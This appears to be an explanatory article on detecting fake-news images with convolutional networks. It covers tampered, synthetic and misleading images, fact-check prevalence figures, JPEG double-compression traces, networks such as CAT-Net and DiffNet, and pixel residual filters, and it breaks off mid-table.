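# Detecting fake-news images with convolutional networks on frequency-domain and pixel-domain data

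## What fake-news images are and what a detector is asked

A fake-news image is any image attached to a false news post. It may be an edited photograph, a computer-generated picture, or an ordinary photograph with a false description. Fact-checkers usually investigate such images by hand, often by searching the web for earlier copies. Computer scientists have tried to automate part of this work with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn from labelled examples to recognise patterns in images. Some CNNs take the image in the pixel domain, as a grid of brightness and colour values, while others take it in the frequency domain, as a list of how much of each coarse or fine wave pattern it contains.

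### Three kinds of fake-news image

*Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2019) defines fake news as a post that is intentionally false and that a checker can show to be false. The term is often used more loosely, but this narrow definition suits detection research. The paper divides the images in such posts into tampered and misleading ones. Generated images were rare in news posts at the time, but they now need their own category.

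A tampered image is a photograph that someone has edited to change its content. In one example from Qi and colleagues, an editor pasted Vladimir Putin into the middle seat at a G-20 meeting, so other world leaders seem to be deep in discussion around him.

A synthetic image is made entirely by an image generator, so there is no original photograph to find. The best-known example is the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that went viral in March 2023.

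A misleading image is unaltered, but what people say about it is false. Qi and colleagues describe a genuine photograph of a 2009 plane crash in New York that people shared in 2014 as the wreck of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of images in fact-checked claims, describes an image of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that was passed off as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya.

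Some images don't fit neatly into these categories. If someone uses a generator to fill in one corner of a real photograph, the result is a tampered image by the definitions above, but Dufour and colleagues count partly generated pictures as AI images. When a satirical montage loses its context and circulates as fact, they treat the missing context as the main manipulation, even though an editor changed the pixels. Other fake-news images hardly depict anything, such as a false sentence on a coloured background or a mocked-up letter from a ministry.

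### Two different questions

Some detectors use a post's image to estimate whether the post is false, while others estimate whether someone altered or generated the image. These two tasks are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ greatly, as the crash photograph shows.

| Image and post | Altered or generated? | Post false? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 crash photograph, captioned as New York | No | No |
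| The same photograph, captioned as MH370 | No | Yes |
| Putin pasted into a G-20 seat, presented as real | Yes | Yes |
| Generated picture, labelled as an illustration, beside an accurate article | Yes | No |

Qi and colleagues formalize the post question as learning a function *f* that predicts a post's label *y* from its image *i*, where *y* is 1 if the post is fake news and 0 if it is real. Because *f* does not take the caption as input, it must return the same value for two posts that carry the same file. For the crash photograph, that value is wrong in one of the two cases. Removing this limit requires more input, such as the text of the post, rather than more training.

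Detection is worth attempting because false posts may tend to carry certain kinds of images. Qi and colleagues argue that misleading images have often been uploaded and downloaded several times, which leaves them with heavier compression damage than images in real news. They also argue that people who write fake news choose more striking and emotional pictures. These are tendencies across many posts, and a detector that relies on them will be wrong about a true report that carries a dramatic, much-copied photograph.

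The question of whether an image was edited or generated has a firmer basis, because both processes leave physical traces in the file. But the answer may have little to do with whether the post is true. A perfect detector of alteration would correctly pass the MH370 picture as genuine, even though the post is false. Dufour and colleagues conclude that pixel-based methods are ineffective against unmodified images, and that a useful tool would have to compare the image with other copies online and with what people said about them.

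Fact-checkers already use reverse image search, which looks up an image to find earlier appearances of it. The search can turn up the original date and place of a misleading image, or the unedited version of a tampered photograph. A synthetic image has no earlier version, and Dufour and colleagues suggest this partly explains why fact checks in 2023 presented originals less often. A detector that looks for traces in the pixels complements the search because it is most needed for synthetic images, where the search is weakest.

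### How common each kind is

The best evidence on the split comes from the AMMeBa survey, whose 83 raters worked through 135,838 English-language fact checks, mostly from after 2016, and finished in November 2023. About 80% of the claims depended on an image, video or sound recording. For claims with images, the raters also recorded how the image supported the falsehood. Dufour and colleagues distinguish context manipulation (misleading images), content manipulation (tampered and synthetic images) and text-based images, where the picture only displays the written claim.

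Context manipulation was the most common of these types in every period with enough data, and content manipulation was the least common. The authors plot the shares over time and give no single percentage for each type in their discussion, so the ranking is safer to quote. The ranking also rests on fewer cases than the headline number, because the raters examined 32,320 pairs of claim and image, plus 14,282 more from claims that used several media items.

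AI-generated images made up a minute share of content manipulations until about the start of 2023, then became prominent in fact checks that spring. By the end of the survey they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits and as altered lettering on objects in a scene. Some of the rise reflects greater attention from fact-checkers, who in early 2023 wrote far more separate articles about each AI image than about each image manipulated in other ways. This excess soon faded. Dufour and colleagues removed duplicate images before computing the shares, but they still think that both the supply of AI images and fact-checkers' interest in them grew.

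Two other findings matter for running a detector on real posts. First, about 80% of the images contained text, and most context manipulations had the false context written on the image itself. The photograph under the text may be unaltered, so a tool that flags the added lettering detects a real change to the file but not the false claim. Second, screenshots, collages and captioned pictures outnumbered plain photographs, but forensic methods generally need something that looks like a photograph. AI images are an exception, since they are almost always plain pictures.

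The survey covers only English-language claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. Raters recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact check mentioned it, so AI images may be undercounted. The survey ended three years ago, when image generators were much weaker.

More recent counts show much more AI. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025 (Full Fact, 2026). By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, Joseph O'Leary wrote in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

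The AI fact checks that Full Fact listed in late November 2026 dealt almost entirely with video, such as a fake lecture by Hannah Arendt, a fake army convoy and a fake Bill Gates prediction. This quarter therefore does not consist mainly of images, and it does not measure how much AI content circulates. Full Fact warns that its staff choose which cases to write about, and its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) offers the jump from four to 27 as an anecdote, without claiming rigour.

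The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which brings together fact-checking organisations across Europe, publishes a broader monthly count of false stories created or manipulated with AI. This count also combines images and video.

| Month | Fact checks involving AI | All fact checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% |
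| September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 15% |

The October 2025 figures come from *OSINT Pulse* (2025), a summary of EDMO's work by the Indian fact-checking site NewsMeter. The December figures come from EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), the June figures from its *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026), and the September figures from its *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). October 2025 and June 2026 had the same number of AI cases, and their shares differ only because the network's total number of fact checks differed. Single events also affect the figure. EDMO attributes June's rise of four percentage points over May mainly to a trend for AI-generated videos of football fans during the World Cup. September's cases included a viral picture of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations.

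ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 94 of 379 fact-checked claims worldwide in May 2026, or 25%, which is closer to Full Fact's figure. This source is weaker, because its numbers imply about a third for the previous period, a large swing, and because, according to ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, a language model sorts the claims.

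On this evidence, AI was involved in roughly an eighth to a quarter of recent fact checks, depending on the source. None of these totals is for still images alone, and none comes with a matching figure for misleading images, so they can't show whether context manipulation is still the most common method. It is certainly still in use. One recent Full Fact check covered AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport, which people had shared side by side as scenes of an attack on Riyadh airport.

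AI involvement also doesn't indicate how badly an item misleads. Full Fact and the University of Westminster assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, images, audio and chatbot statements. They judged 94 substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate, according to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*.

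### Images as numbers and as frequencies

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each point of the grid, or pixel, has one value, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers.

Frequency is a way to describe how quickly those numbers change from one pixel to the next. Take two rows of eight greyscale pixels, one from a clear sky and one from grass:

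- Sky: 200, 201, 201, 202, 202, 203, 203, 204
- Grass: 90, 160, 70, 150, 85, 170, 60, 140

The coarsest pattern a row can contain is a flat one, and its amount is the row's average, which is 202 for the sky and about 116 for the grass. The finest pattern alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel. Its amount is the first pixel minus the second, plus the third and so on, with the total divided by eight. This gives −0.5 for the sky, which has almost no fine detail, and about −39.4 for the grass, which has a lot. The minus sign only means that the row starts on the darker half of the pattern.

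Other patterns fall between the flat one and the alternating one in fineness. Eight suitable patterns are enough to rebuild any row of eight pixels exactly, so describing the row this way does not by itself lose any information. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, applies the same idea to blocks of 8×8 pixels with 64 patterns, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This description can help detection because compression, editing and generation can all disturb the fine patterns in regular ways that a person looking at the picture would not notice.

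### What a convolutional network computes

A CNN consists of layers of small filters. A filter is a short list or small grid of weights that the network slides across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives −200 + 402 − 201 = 1 on the second pixel of the sky row and −90 + 320 − 70 = 160 on the second pixel of the grass row. If an editor pastes something into the sky and the brightness jumps from 202 to 215 at the seam, the filter gives −202 + 404 − 215 = −13 on the last pixel before the jump. Few viewers would see that seam, but a response of −13 stands out against neighbouring responses close to zero.

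A convolutional network has many filters in each layer. After each layer it applies a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The next layer slides its own filters over these responses and so combines information from a wider area. At the end, the network turns the final responses into a score, typically between 0 and 1. The weights start out random. Training compares the score for each example with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over thousands or millions of examples.

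According to Qi and colleagues, the early layers of a convolutional network usually respond to colours, lines and shapes, and later layers to whole objects. Some low-level detail is lost in the later layers. This suits tasks such as telling cats from dogs, but it is a handicap when the evidence is a faint seam or a compression pattern. Much of the design work in image forensics goes into preserving that detail.

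A convolutional network can take a row or grid of frequency values as input just as well as pixels, because its filters only multiply and add. The training labels, not the architecture, determine which of the two questions the network addresses. A network trained on posts labeled true or false learns whatever in the images correlates with false posts, while one trained on images labeled as edited or unedited learns whatever correlates with editing, which may or may not be the editing itself.

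### Generators

Most synthetic images in detection research come from two families of generator. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the other network learns to separate those images from real ones. Training improves both until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from photographs.

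A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to images. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a written description.

Many generators of both families first work on a small internal grid and then enlarge it to full size. This enlargement, called upsampling, leaves some of the traces that detectors use.

### How researchers measure a detector

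By convention, a fake image is called a "positive" and a real one a "negative". A detector gives each image a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which an image counts as fake. Suppose a test has 500 fake and 500 real images, and the detector flags 400 of the fakes and 50 of the real ones.

- The true positive rate is the share of fake images that the detector labels fake: 400 of 500, or 80%.
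- The true negative rate is the share of real images that it labels real: 450 of 500, or 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all images that it labels correctly: 850 of 1,000, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are fake: 400 of 450, or about 89%.

A lower threshold for labeling an image fake catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real images, so a true positive rate means little without the true negative rate. Precision falls when fakes are rarer than in the test data. A useless detector can still have high accuracy. If only 50 of 1,000 images are fake, a program that labels every image real is 95% accurate.

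The area under the curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three real images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

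A high AUC does not guarantee usable decisions. For example, if images from a new generator score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 while real images score 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1. But if the threshold is still 0.5, the detector labels every image real, so its true positive rate is zero and its accuracy is 50%. The operator needs some labelled examples from the new generator to reset the threshold.

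## JPEG traces and the networks that read them

An edited photograph usually reaches the public as a JPEG that has been compressed twice, once when the camera saved the original and again when the editor saved the result. The second save leaves regular gaps and bumps in the image's frequency values, and a pasted region usually lacks them. Researchers have looked for this difference since the early 2000s, at first with hand-designed statistics and since 2016 with CNNs.

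### Saving a picture once

A JPEG encoder converts the picture's colours into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Forensic networks mostly use only the brightness channel. The encoder cuts it into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every pixel so that the values centre on zero, and computes 64 discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients for each block:

C(u, v) = a(u) · a(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ B(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

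B(x, y) is the pixel in column x and row y, and both sums run from 0 to 7. The numbers u and v, also from 0 to 7, set how fine the wave pattern is across and down the block. The scaling factor a is 1/√8 when its argument is 0 and 1/2 otherwise. With this scaling, C(0, 0) is eight times the block's average pixel value.

The encoder then quantises the coefficients by dividing each one by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. The 64 step sizes form the quantisation table, and the file stores this table and the whole numbers, not the pixels. The quality factor scales a reference table up or down. In the standard tables, the largest step is 121 at quality 50 and 24 at quality 90.

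In one block, all eight rows equal the sky row used earlier (200, 201, 201, 202, 202, 203, 203, 204), and in another, all eight equal the grass row (90, 160, 70, 150, 85, 170, 60, 140). At quality 50, three of their coefficients are as follows.

| Coefficient | Step | Sky: exact | Sky: stored | Sky: decoded | Grass: exact | Grass: stored | Grass: decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(0, 0), block average | 16 | 592 | 37 | 592 | −99 | −6 | −96 |
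| C(1, 0), coarse wave across | 11 | −9.5 | −1 | −11 | −12.4 | −1 | −11 |
| C(7, 0), finest wave across | 61 | −1.9 | 0 | 0 | −300.1 | −5 | −305 |

To decode, a program multiplies each stored number by its step, runs the transform backwards, adds 128, and rounds every pixel to a whole number between 0 and 255. The sky row comes back as 200, 200, 201, 202, 202, 203, 204, 204. Two of its eight pixels have changed by one, which nobody would notice. The encoder needed only two non-zero numbers to represent the block's 64 pixels.

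The decoded column matters most for forensics. Apart from small errors from pixel rounding, every coefficient of a decoded JPEG is a multiple of its quantization step.

### Saving it again

Suppose a camera used a quantization step of 5 at some frequency, so the decoded coefficients there are multiples of 5. An editor changes something elsewhere in the picture and saves it with a step of 3. The encoder divides each coefficient by 3 and rounds the result, so 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 become 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. In a histogram of the stored values, bins 1, 4, 6 and 9 are empty, and the pattern repeats every five bins.

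With the steps reversed, no bin stays empty, but the bins fill unevenly. Dividing 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 by 5 gives 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, so after rounding, bin 1 receives 3 and 6, bin 2 receives 9 and 12, and bin 3 receives only 15. This pattern repeats every three bins. The table shows how many original values land in each bin if every whole-number coefficient occurs once before the first save.

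| Saves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Step 5, then step 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Step 5 only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 3, then step 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In a real photograph, small coefficients are far more common than large ones, so the histogram slopes down on both sides of zero, and the gaps or bumps interrupt that slope.

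Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, give the general rule. For a first step q₁ and a second step q₂, the number of original values that end up in bin u is

n(u) = q₁ · (⌊(q₂/q₁)(u + ½)⌋ − ⌈(q₂/q₁)(u − ½)⌉ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. The bracket counts the multiples of q₁ that round into the bin. The pattern repeats every q₁/gcd(q₁, q₂) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

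Kwon and colleagues apply this to a picture saved at quality 70 and then at 90, with quantization steps of 7 and 2 at one low frequency. The period is 7, and bins 1, 2, 5 and 6 of every seven stay empty. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5, halfway between bins 3 and 4. The formula counts such a value in both bins, but in a real file the encoder's rounding rule determines which bin it falls in. Camera makers and editing programs round differently, so actual histograms are messier than the formula suggests.

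If the two quantization steps are equal, the histogram's period is 1 and the second save leaves no periodic trace. With a step of 5 both times, for example, multiples of 5 return to the same bins as after the first save. The period is also 1 when a step of 2 is followed by a step of 6, because every bin then receives three multiples of 2. A quantization table has 64 steps, one for each frequency, so a trace that is missing at one frequency may still appear at another, but two saves with identical tables leave almost no trace at any frequency.

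Saving a JPEG again with the same quantization table leaves only tiny errors from rounding pixels and cutting off values outside 0 to 255. *Detection of Double JPEG Compression with the Same Quantization Matrix* (2018) describes a CNN that takes images of these errors as input. The errors can also disappear. *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) proves that JPEG has fixed points, which are images that don't change when saved again with the same table.

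### Why a pasted region looks different

The arithmetic above assumes that both saves divide the picture into the same blocks. If someone crops three columns from the left edge before saving again, each new block straddles two old ones. Its coefficients mix values from both and are no longer multiples of the old steps, so the gaps fill in.

An object pasted from another JPEG keeps its old block grid, which can sit in 8 × 8 = 64 positions relative to the grid of the new background. Only one of these matches, so with probability 63/64 the pasted region has a histogram like that of an image saved once. An object from an uncompressed source also has such a histogram, because it has no earlier JPEG trace.

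The untouched background of a tampered photograph keeps its grid and shows the double-compression pattern, so the region without that pattern is the suspicious one. Blocks on the outline of the object contain pixels of both kinds and follow neither pattern.

The grid can also be evidence. The sky block above has 62 zeros among its 64 stored values, and a program can find the grid by trying different positions and choosing the one that gives the most zeros. Zero, a method in the software library described in *PhotoHolmes* (2024), flags regions where the grid is shifted or missing. Error level analysis, an older technique that re-saves a picture and compares the resulting errors across it, is used to check the pixels for the same mixed history.

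### The first networks on DCT histograms

A CNN slides the same filter over its whole input, which works when neighbouring numbers have the same kind of meaning everywhere. Raw DCT coefficients do not meet this condition, because neighbouring coefficients within a block describe waves of different frequencies, and the filter treats them as if they were the same kind of value.

In a histogram, by contrast, neighbouring numbers are counts for neighbouring values. The filter −1, 2, −1 from the earlier example gives 0 everywhere on the evenly filled row 3, 3, 3, 3. On the double-compressed row 5, 0, 5, 5, 0, 5 it gives −10 at each empty bin and 5 at each filled bin between them. A histogram also has the same length for any patch size.

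Wang and Zhang (2016) were the first to give such histograms to a CNN. For each patch of 64×64 pixels, they took the nine lowest frequencies after the block average and counted how often each value from −5 to 5 occurred, giving 9 × 11 = 99 numbers. Two convolutional layers with 100 filters each process these numbers, and further layers use their output to estimate the probability that the patch was saved only once.

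The file's header gives the second quality factor but not the first, so Wang and Zhang trained eight networks, one for each second quality factor from 60 to 95 in steps of 5. On 64×64 patches, accuracy was about 73% when the second factor was 60 and 80% when it was 80. A patch of this size has only 64 blocks, so each histogram is built from 64 values, and some bins are empty by chance.

To find a pasted region, the network scored a window as it moved across the picture eight pixels at a time, and each score was assigned to the window's central 8×8 block. The test images were high-resolution photographs with a pasted rectangle. The AUC was 1.00 for JPEG quality 60 followed by 90, 0.89 for 90 followed by 60, and 0.51, which is chance level, for 95 followed by 80. When the two qualities were equal, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.68.

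Barni, Bondi and colleagues (2017), in *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared three inputs: the pixels, a noise residual (the image minus a denoised copy of itself) and DCT histograms. The histogram network computes the DCT coefficients and their histograms from the pixels, so it also works on pictures converted to a format such as PNG. They made more than three million patches of 64×64 and 256×256 pixels from about 8,000 uncompressed photographs.

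The histogram network was the most accurate when the JPEG grids of the two saves matched. Detectors trained on matching grids fell to about 50% accuracy on misaligned ones, and even after retraining, the histogram network did worse than the pixel and residual networks. The residual network could also detect two saves at the same quality if the grid had shifted between them. When both saves were at quality 85, it was 79% accurate on small patches and 95% on large ones.

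Barni and colleagues also tested the residual network on JPEG qualities outside its training set. A version trained with a second quality of 85 reached 96% accuracy on small patches saved at quality 55 and then 85, but 50% on patches saved at 80 and then 90. Processing between the saves also lowered accuracy, to around 80% after cropping, 62% after light blurring and around 30% after resizing.

Amerini, Uricchio and colleagues (2017) set a harder task in *Localization of JPEG double compression through multi-domain convolutional neural networks*. Their networks had to classify each 64×64 patch as uncompressed, saved once or saved twice, and estimate the quality of the first save if there were two. One network took pixels, another took histograms with 101 bins for each of nine frequencies (909 numbers), and a third combined the two. The table shows the share of patches in a class that each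 network identified correctly, averaged over second-save qualities from 60 to 95 and excluding pairs in which both saves had the same quality.

| Patch | Pixels | Histograms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved once | 82% | 67% | 92% |
| First save at quality 60 | 79% | 97% | 97% |
| First save at quality 75 | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| First save at quality 90 | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| First save at quality 95 | 76% | 30% | 84% |

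The sharp drop in the histogram column at quality 95 follows from the period rule. At that quality, the standard tables assign a step of 1 to eight of the nine frequencies this network uses. A first step of 1 always gives period 1, so the histograms hold almost no trace of it. The pixels evidently hold some trace, and the combined network benefits from them.

All three studies used a few round-number quality factors and trained a separate network for each quality factor of the second compression. Real files vary far more, and these early designs look weaker in later comparisons on more varied data.

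### CAT-Net and the location of pasted regions

Histograms pool all the blocks of a patch and so lose the position of each value, which is a drawback for finding an edit. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-branch convolutional neural network for detecting double JPEG compression*, fed raw coefficients to a network with several branches, designed around JPEG's separate frequencies. Their network still only judged whether an image had been saved twice.

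CAT-Net (Compression Artifact Tracing Network), which Kwon and colleagues built, marks the edited pixels. It treats the value of a coefficient as a label instead of a quantity:

1. The network turns the grid of coefficients into 21 layers of zeros and ones. Layer 3 has a 1 wherever the coefficient is 3 or −3, and layer 20 has a 1 wherever it is 20 or more in size. Averaging a layer over all blocks gives one bar of the histogram, so the layers contain the histogram and also keep every value in its place.
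2. The first filters skip from each coefficient to the one eight positions away, which is the same frequency in the next block. They never mix frequencies.
3. The network multiplies the responses by the quantisation steps, as a decoder would, and keeps both versions.
4. It sorts the results into separate channels for the 64 frequencies. Ordinary filters can then take over.

A parallel branch processes the colour pixels, and the final layers combine both branches into a map that gives each pixel a probability of tampering. During training, every crop must start at a multiple of eight pixels, or the frequencies would end up in the wrong channels.

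Kwon and colleagues first trained the DCT branch to tell images saved once from images saved twice. They used about a million images with 1,120 different quantisation tables, which Park and colleagues had published in 2018, and tested several designs on the same data. Here a "positive" is an image saved twice.

| Input to the network | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
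| Raw coefficients, general-purpose networks | 54.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Histograms, values −5 to 5 | 73.1% | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| Histograms, values −60 to 60 | 84.5% | 78.4% | 90.5% |
| Histograms and quantisation table | 92.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CAT-Net's DCT branch, without table | 91.7% | 85.0% | 97.4% |
| CAT-Net's DCT branch, with table | 93.9% | 89.4% | 97.8% |

Wang and Zhang proposed one of the two smaller histogram designs, and Barni and colleagues proposed the other. Park's design also takes the quantisation table. The general-purpose networks learned nothing from raw coefficients and labelled every image single-compressed, which was correct for 54% of the images. Four networks given pixels did the same. The pixel networks that succeeded in 2017 probably had a much easier task, since each handled only one second-compression quality and a few first-compression qualities. The quantisation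 table helps because the same histogram can be normal for one step size and suspicious for another.

Researchers usually measure how well a network locates edits by its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate over pixels. If an edit covers 1,000 pixels and a network marks 800, 600 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its true positive rate is 60% and its F1 is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues tested CAT-Net on six datasets that it had not trained on, and the results on four of them show why it performs well.

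| Dataset | Source photographs | CAT-Net | Pixel branch alone | DCT branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP | JPEG | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Carvalho | JPEG | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Columbia | Never compressed | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| CoMoFoD | Never compressed | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

On GRIP, none of the ten methods compared with CAT-Net scored above 0.11. CAT-Net did worse than its own pixel branch on CoMoFoD, a dataset made from uncompressed photographs, with the edits hidden by blur, noise and other processing. When CAT-Net was not first trained on double compression, its score on GRIP fell to 0.25, while its score on Columbia rose slightly.

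These scores are generous in that Kwon and colleagues used the better of the network's map and its inverse for each image, since it is sometimes unclear which of two regions is the foreign one. A map that marked the whole background and left the pasted object unmarked would therefore count as a success. The scores mainly measure how well CAT-Net separates two regions, and less how well it identifies the one the editor added.

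### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on DCT coefficients concerns documents such as receipts, forms and bank statements, where a forger may change a single digit. The networks from this work are relevant to fake-news images that show a doctored letter or certificate, but their scores may not carry over to photographs.

Like CAT-Net, the document networks DTD (2023) and FFDN (2024) take the pixels, the DCT coefficients and the quantisation table as input. All three depend on an intact block grid. *ADCD-Net* (2025) learns to score how suitable an image's DCT features are, and gives them less weight when the grid is disturbed.

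Another weakness is that a quality factor does not identify a table, because camera makers and software companies use their own. Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026) report in *DocQT* that a picture saved at quality 80 in Photoshop has tables equivalent to quality 91 in libjpeg, the common open-source encoder. They collected the brightness tables from real files sent to MAIF, a French insurer, and found 859 different ones. The public document datasets whose tables they counted had between one and six.

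They then trained FFDN twice, once on images recompressed at ordinary quality factors from 30 to 100 and once on images recompressed with the insurer's tables. On DocTamper, a large dataset of document edits made by software, both versions had an F1 above 0.92 when the test images were not recompressed. When the researchers recompressed the test images with the insurer's tables, F1 was 0.71 for the ordinary training and 0.85 for the matched training. Mesorch, a network that does not take the quantisation table as input, scored 0.70 with either training. Using the table as input therefore helps only if the training data contain realistic tables.

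The matched training also reduced false alarms. On genuine insurance images recompressed with the insurer's tables, FFDN wrongly marked 0.9 pixels in 10,000 instead of 2.3. Under the same test conditions, the matched training cuts the rate by a factor of 1.8 to 3.9, depending on the recompression. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues report a nearly tenfold reduction, which compares the two networks under different test conditions.

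Neither kind of training helped with forgeries made by hand. On RTM, a dataset of manual document edits that the researchers kept out of training, no version of either network scored above 0.08.

*Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (Dhouib, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffNet, the newest network of this type. For each pair of coefficient value and quantisation step, DiffNet looks up a short list of learned numbers and adds information about the frequency and the whole quantisation table to it. Replacing this lookup with a plain linear calculation lowered the average F1 from 0.515 to 0.494, which supports treating coefficients as labels, as CAT-Net does.

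DiffNet also passes its internal features through filters whose weights sum to zero, such as −1, 2, −1. These filters respond to differences between neighbouring areas and ignore what those areas share. They are meant to keep the network from memorising patterns specific to the program that made the training forgeries.

| Network | Other document collections, mostly automatic edits | Edits made by people |
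|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.298 | 0.097 |
| DTD | 0.247 | 0.132 |
| FFDN | 0.301 | 0.270 |
| *ADCD-Net* | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| DiffNet | 0.515 | 0.304 |

The figures are average F1 scores for locating edits, after training on automatically generated forgeries. The two columns use different training sets and different ways of averaging, so scores can only be compared within a column. DiffNet scores highest in both, but its 0.304 on human-made edits is low. On the same edits, its F1 for deciding whether a document contains an edit at all was 0.640. Dhouib and colleagues point to edits on blank background, where the forger had smoothed over the traces, leaving little evidence.

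### What a double-compression trace proves

A double-compression trace proves that a program saved the picture as a JPEG at least twice, but not that anyone edited it in between. A phone saves a photograph as a JPEG, and a platform saves it again on upload with its own settings, so almost every reposted picture has the trace. A synthetic image also has it if its maker saved it as a JPEG before posting it.

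Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reposted pictures are tampered, and that a JPEG trace appears in 95% of both the tampered and the untampered pictures. Flagging every picture with the trace would catch 95 tampered pictures and 855 others. The precision is 10%, the same as the share of tampered pictures in the whole set, so the trace doesn't help identify them.

Many widely shared pictures have been saved more than twice. *DCT-domain Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Multiple JPEG Compression Classification* (2017) cites earlier work that could count at most four compressions from the histogram of a single frequency. Because the number of saves gives some indication of how a picture has circulated, Qi and colleagues included a branch for DCT histograms in their Multi-domain Visual Neural Network, which classifies whole posts.

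A difference within one picture is much better evidence. If the background shows the double pattern and one figure in it does not, that figure was probably changed between the saves. The change may still be harmless, since a caption, a logo or a blurred face can produce the same kind of difference. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues note that people also add highlighting, notes and watermarks to documents for legitimate reasons.

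Finding no difference proves even less, because an editor may have started from an uncompressed original, saved with the same quantization table as the camera, or resized the result. A strong final compression can also erase the earlier pattern.

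## Editing traces in the pixels

A pasted figure usually differs from its new background in more than its compression history. It may come from another camera, and the editor has probably resized it or softened its outline. Each of these alters how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, often by only a few brightness levels, even in a photograph that was never a JPEG. A CNN can detect these differences in the pixels if the picture's content does not mask them.

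### Content and residual

Bayar and Stamm (2016) pointed out in *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection* that CNNs in their usual form learn what an image contains rather than how it was edited. Pixel brightness in a photograph can vary from 0 to 255, while an edit may change it by only two or three levels. If the edited photographs in a training set happen to contain more people, a filter that responds to faces lowers the training error faster than one that responds to a change in grain.

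Forensic networks predict each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the prediction from the actual value. The difference, called the residual, consists mostly of noise and traces of processing. Filters that do this are called high-pass filters because they keep fine detail and remove gradual changes in brightness.

A simple filter averages the pixels above, below, left and right (weight ¼ each) and subtracts the pixel in the middle (weight −1). In the grid below, the first four columns belong to a grainy photograph and the last four to a smoother one that an editor pasted in. The underlying brightness rises by 2 per column across the whole grid.

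| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 106 | 105 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| 2 | 98 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| 3 | 102 | 101 | 105 | 104 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| 4 | 99 | 103 | 102 | 107 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |

For the pixel in row 2, column 2, the neighbours are 100, 101, 98 and 103. Their average is 100.5, the pixel is 104, and the residual is −3.5. The filter gives these values for all pixels that have four neighbours:

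| Row | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
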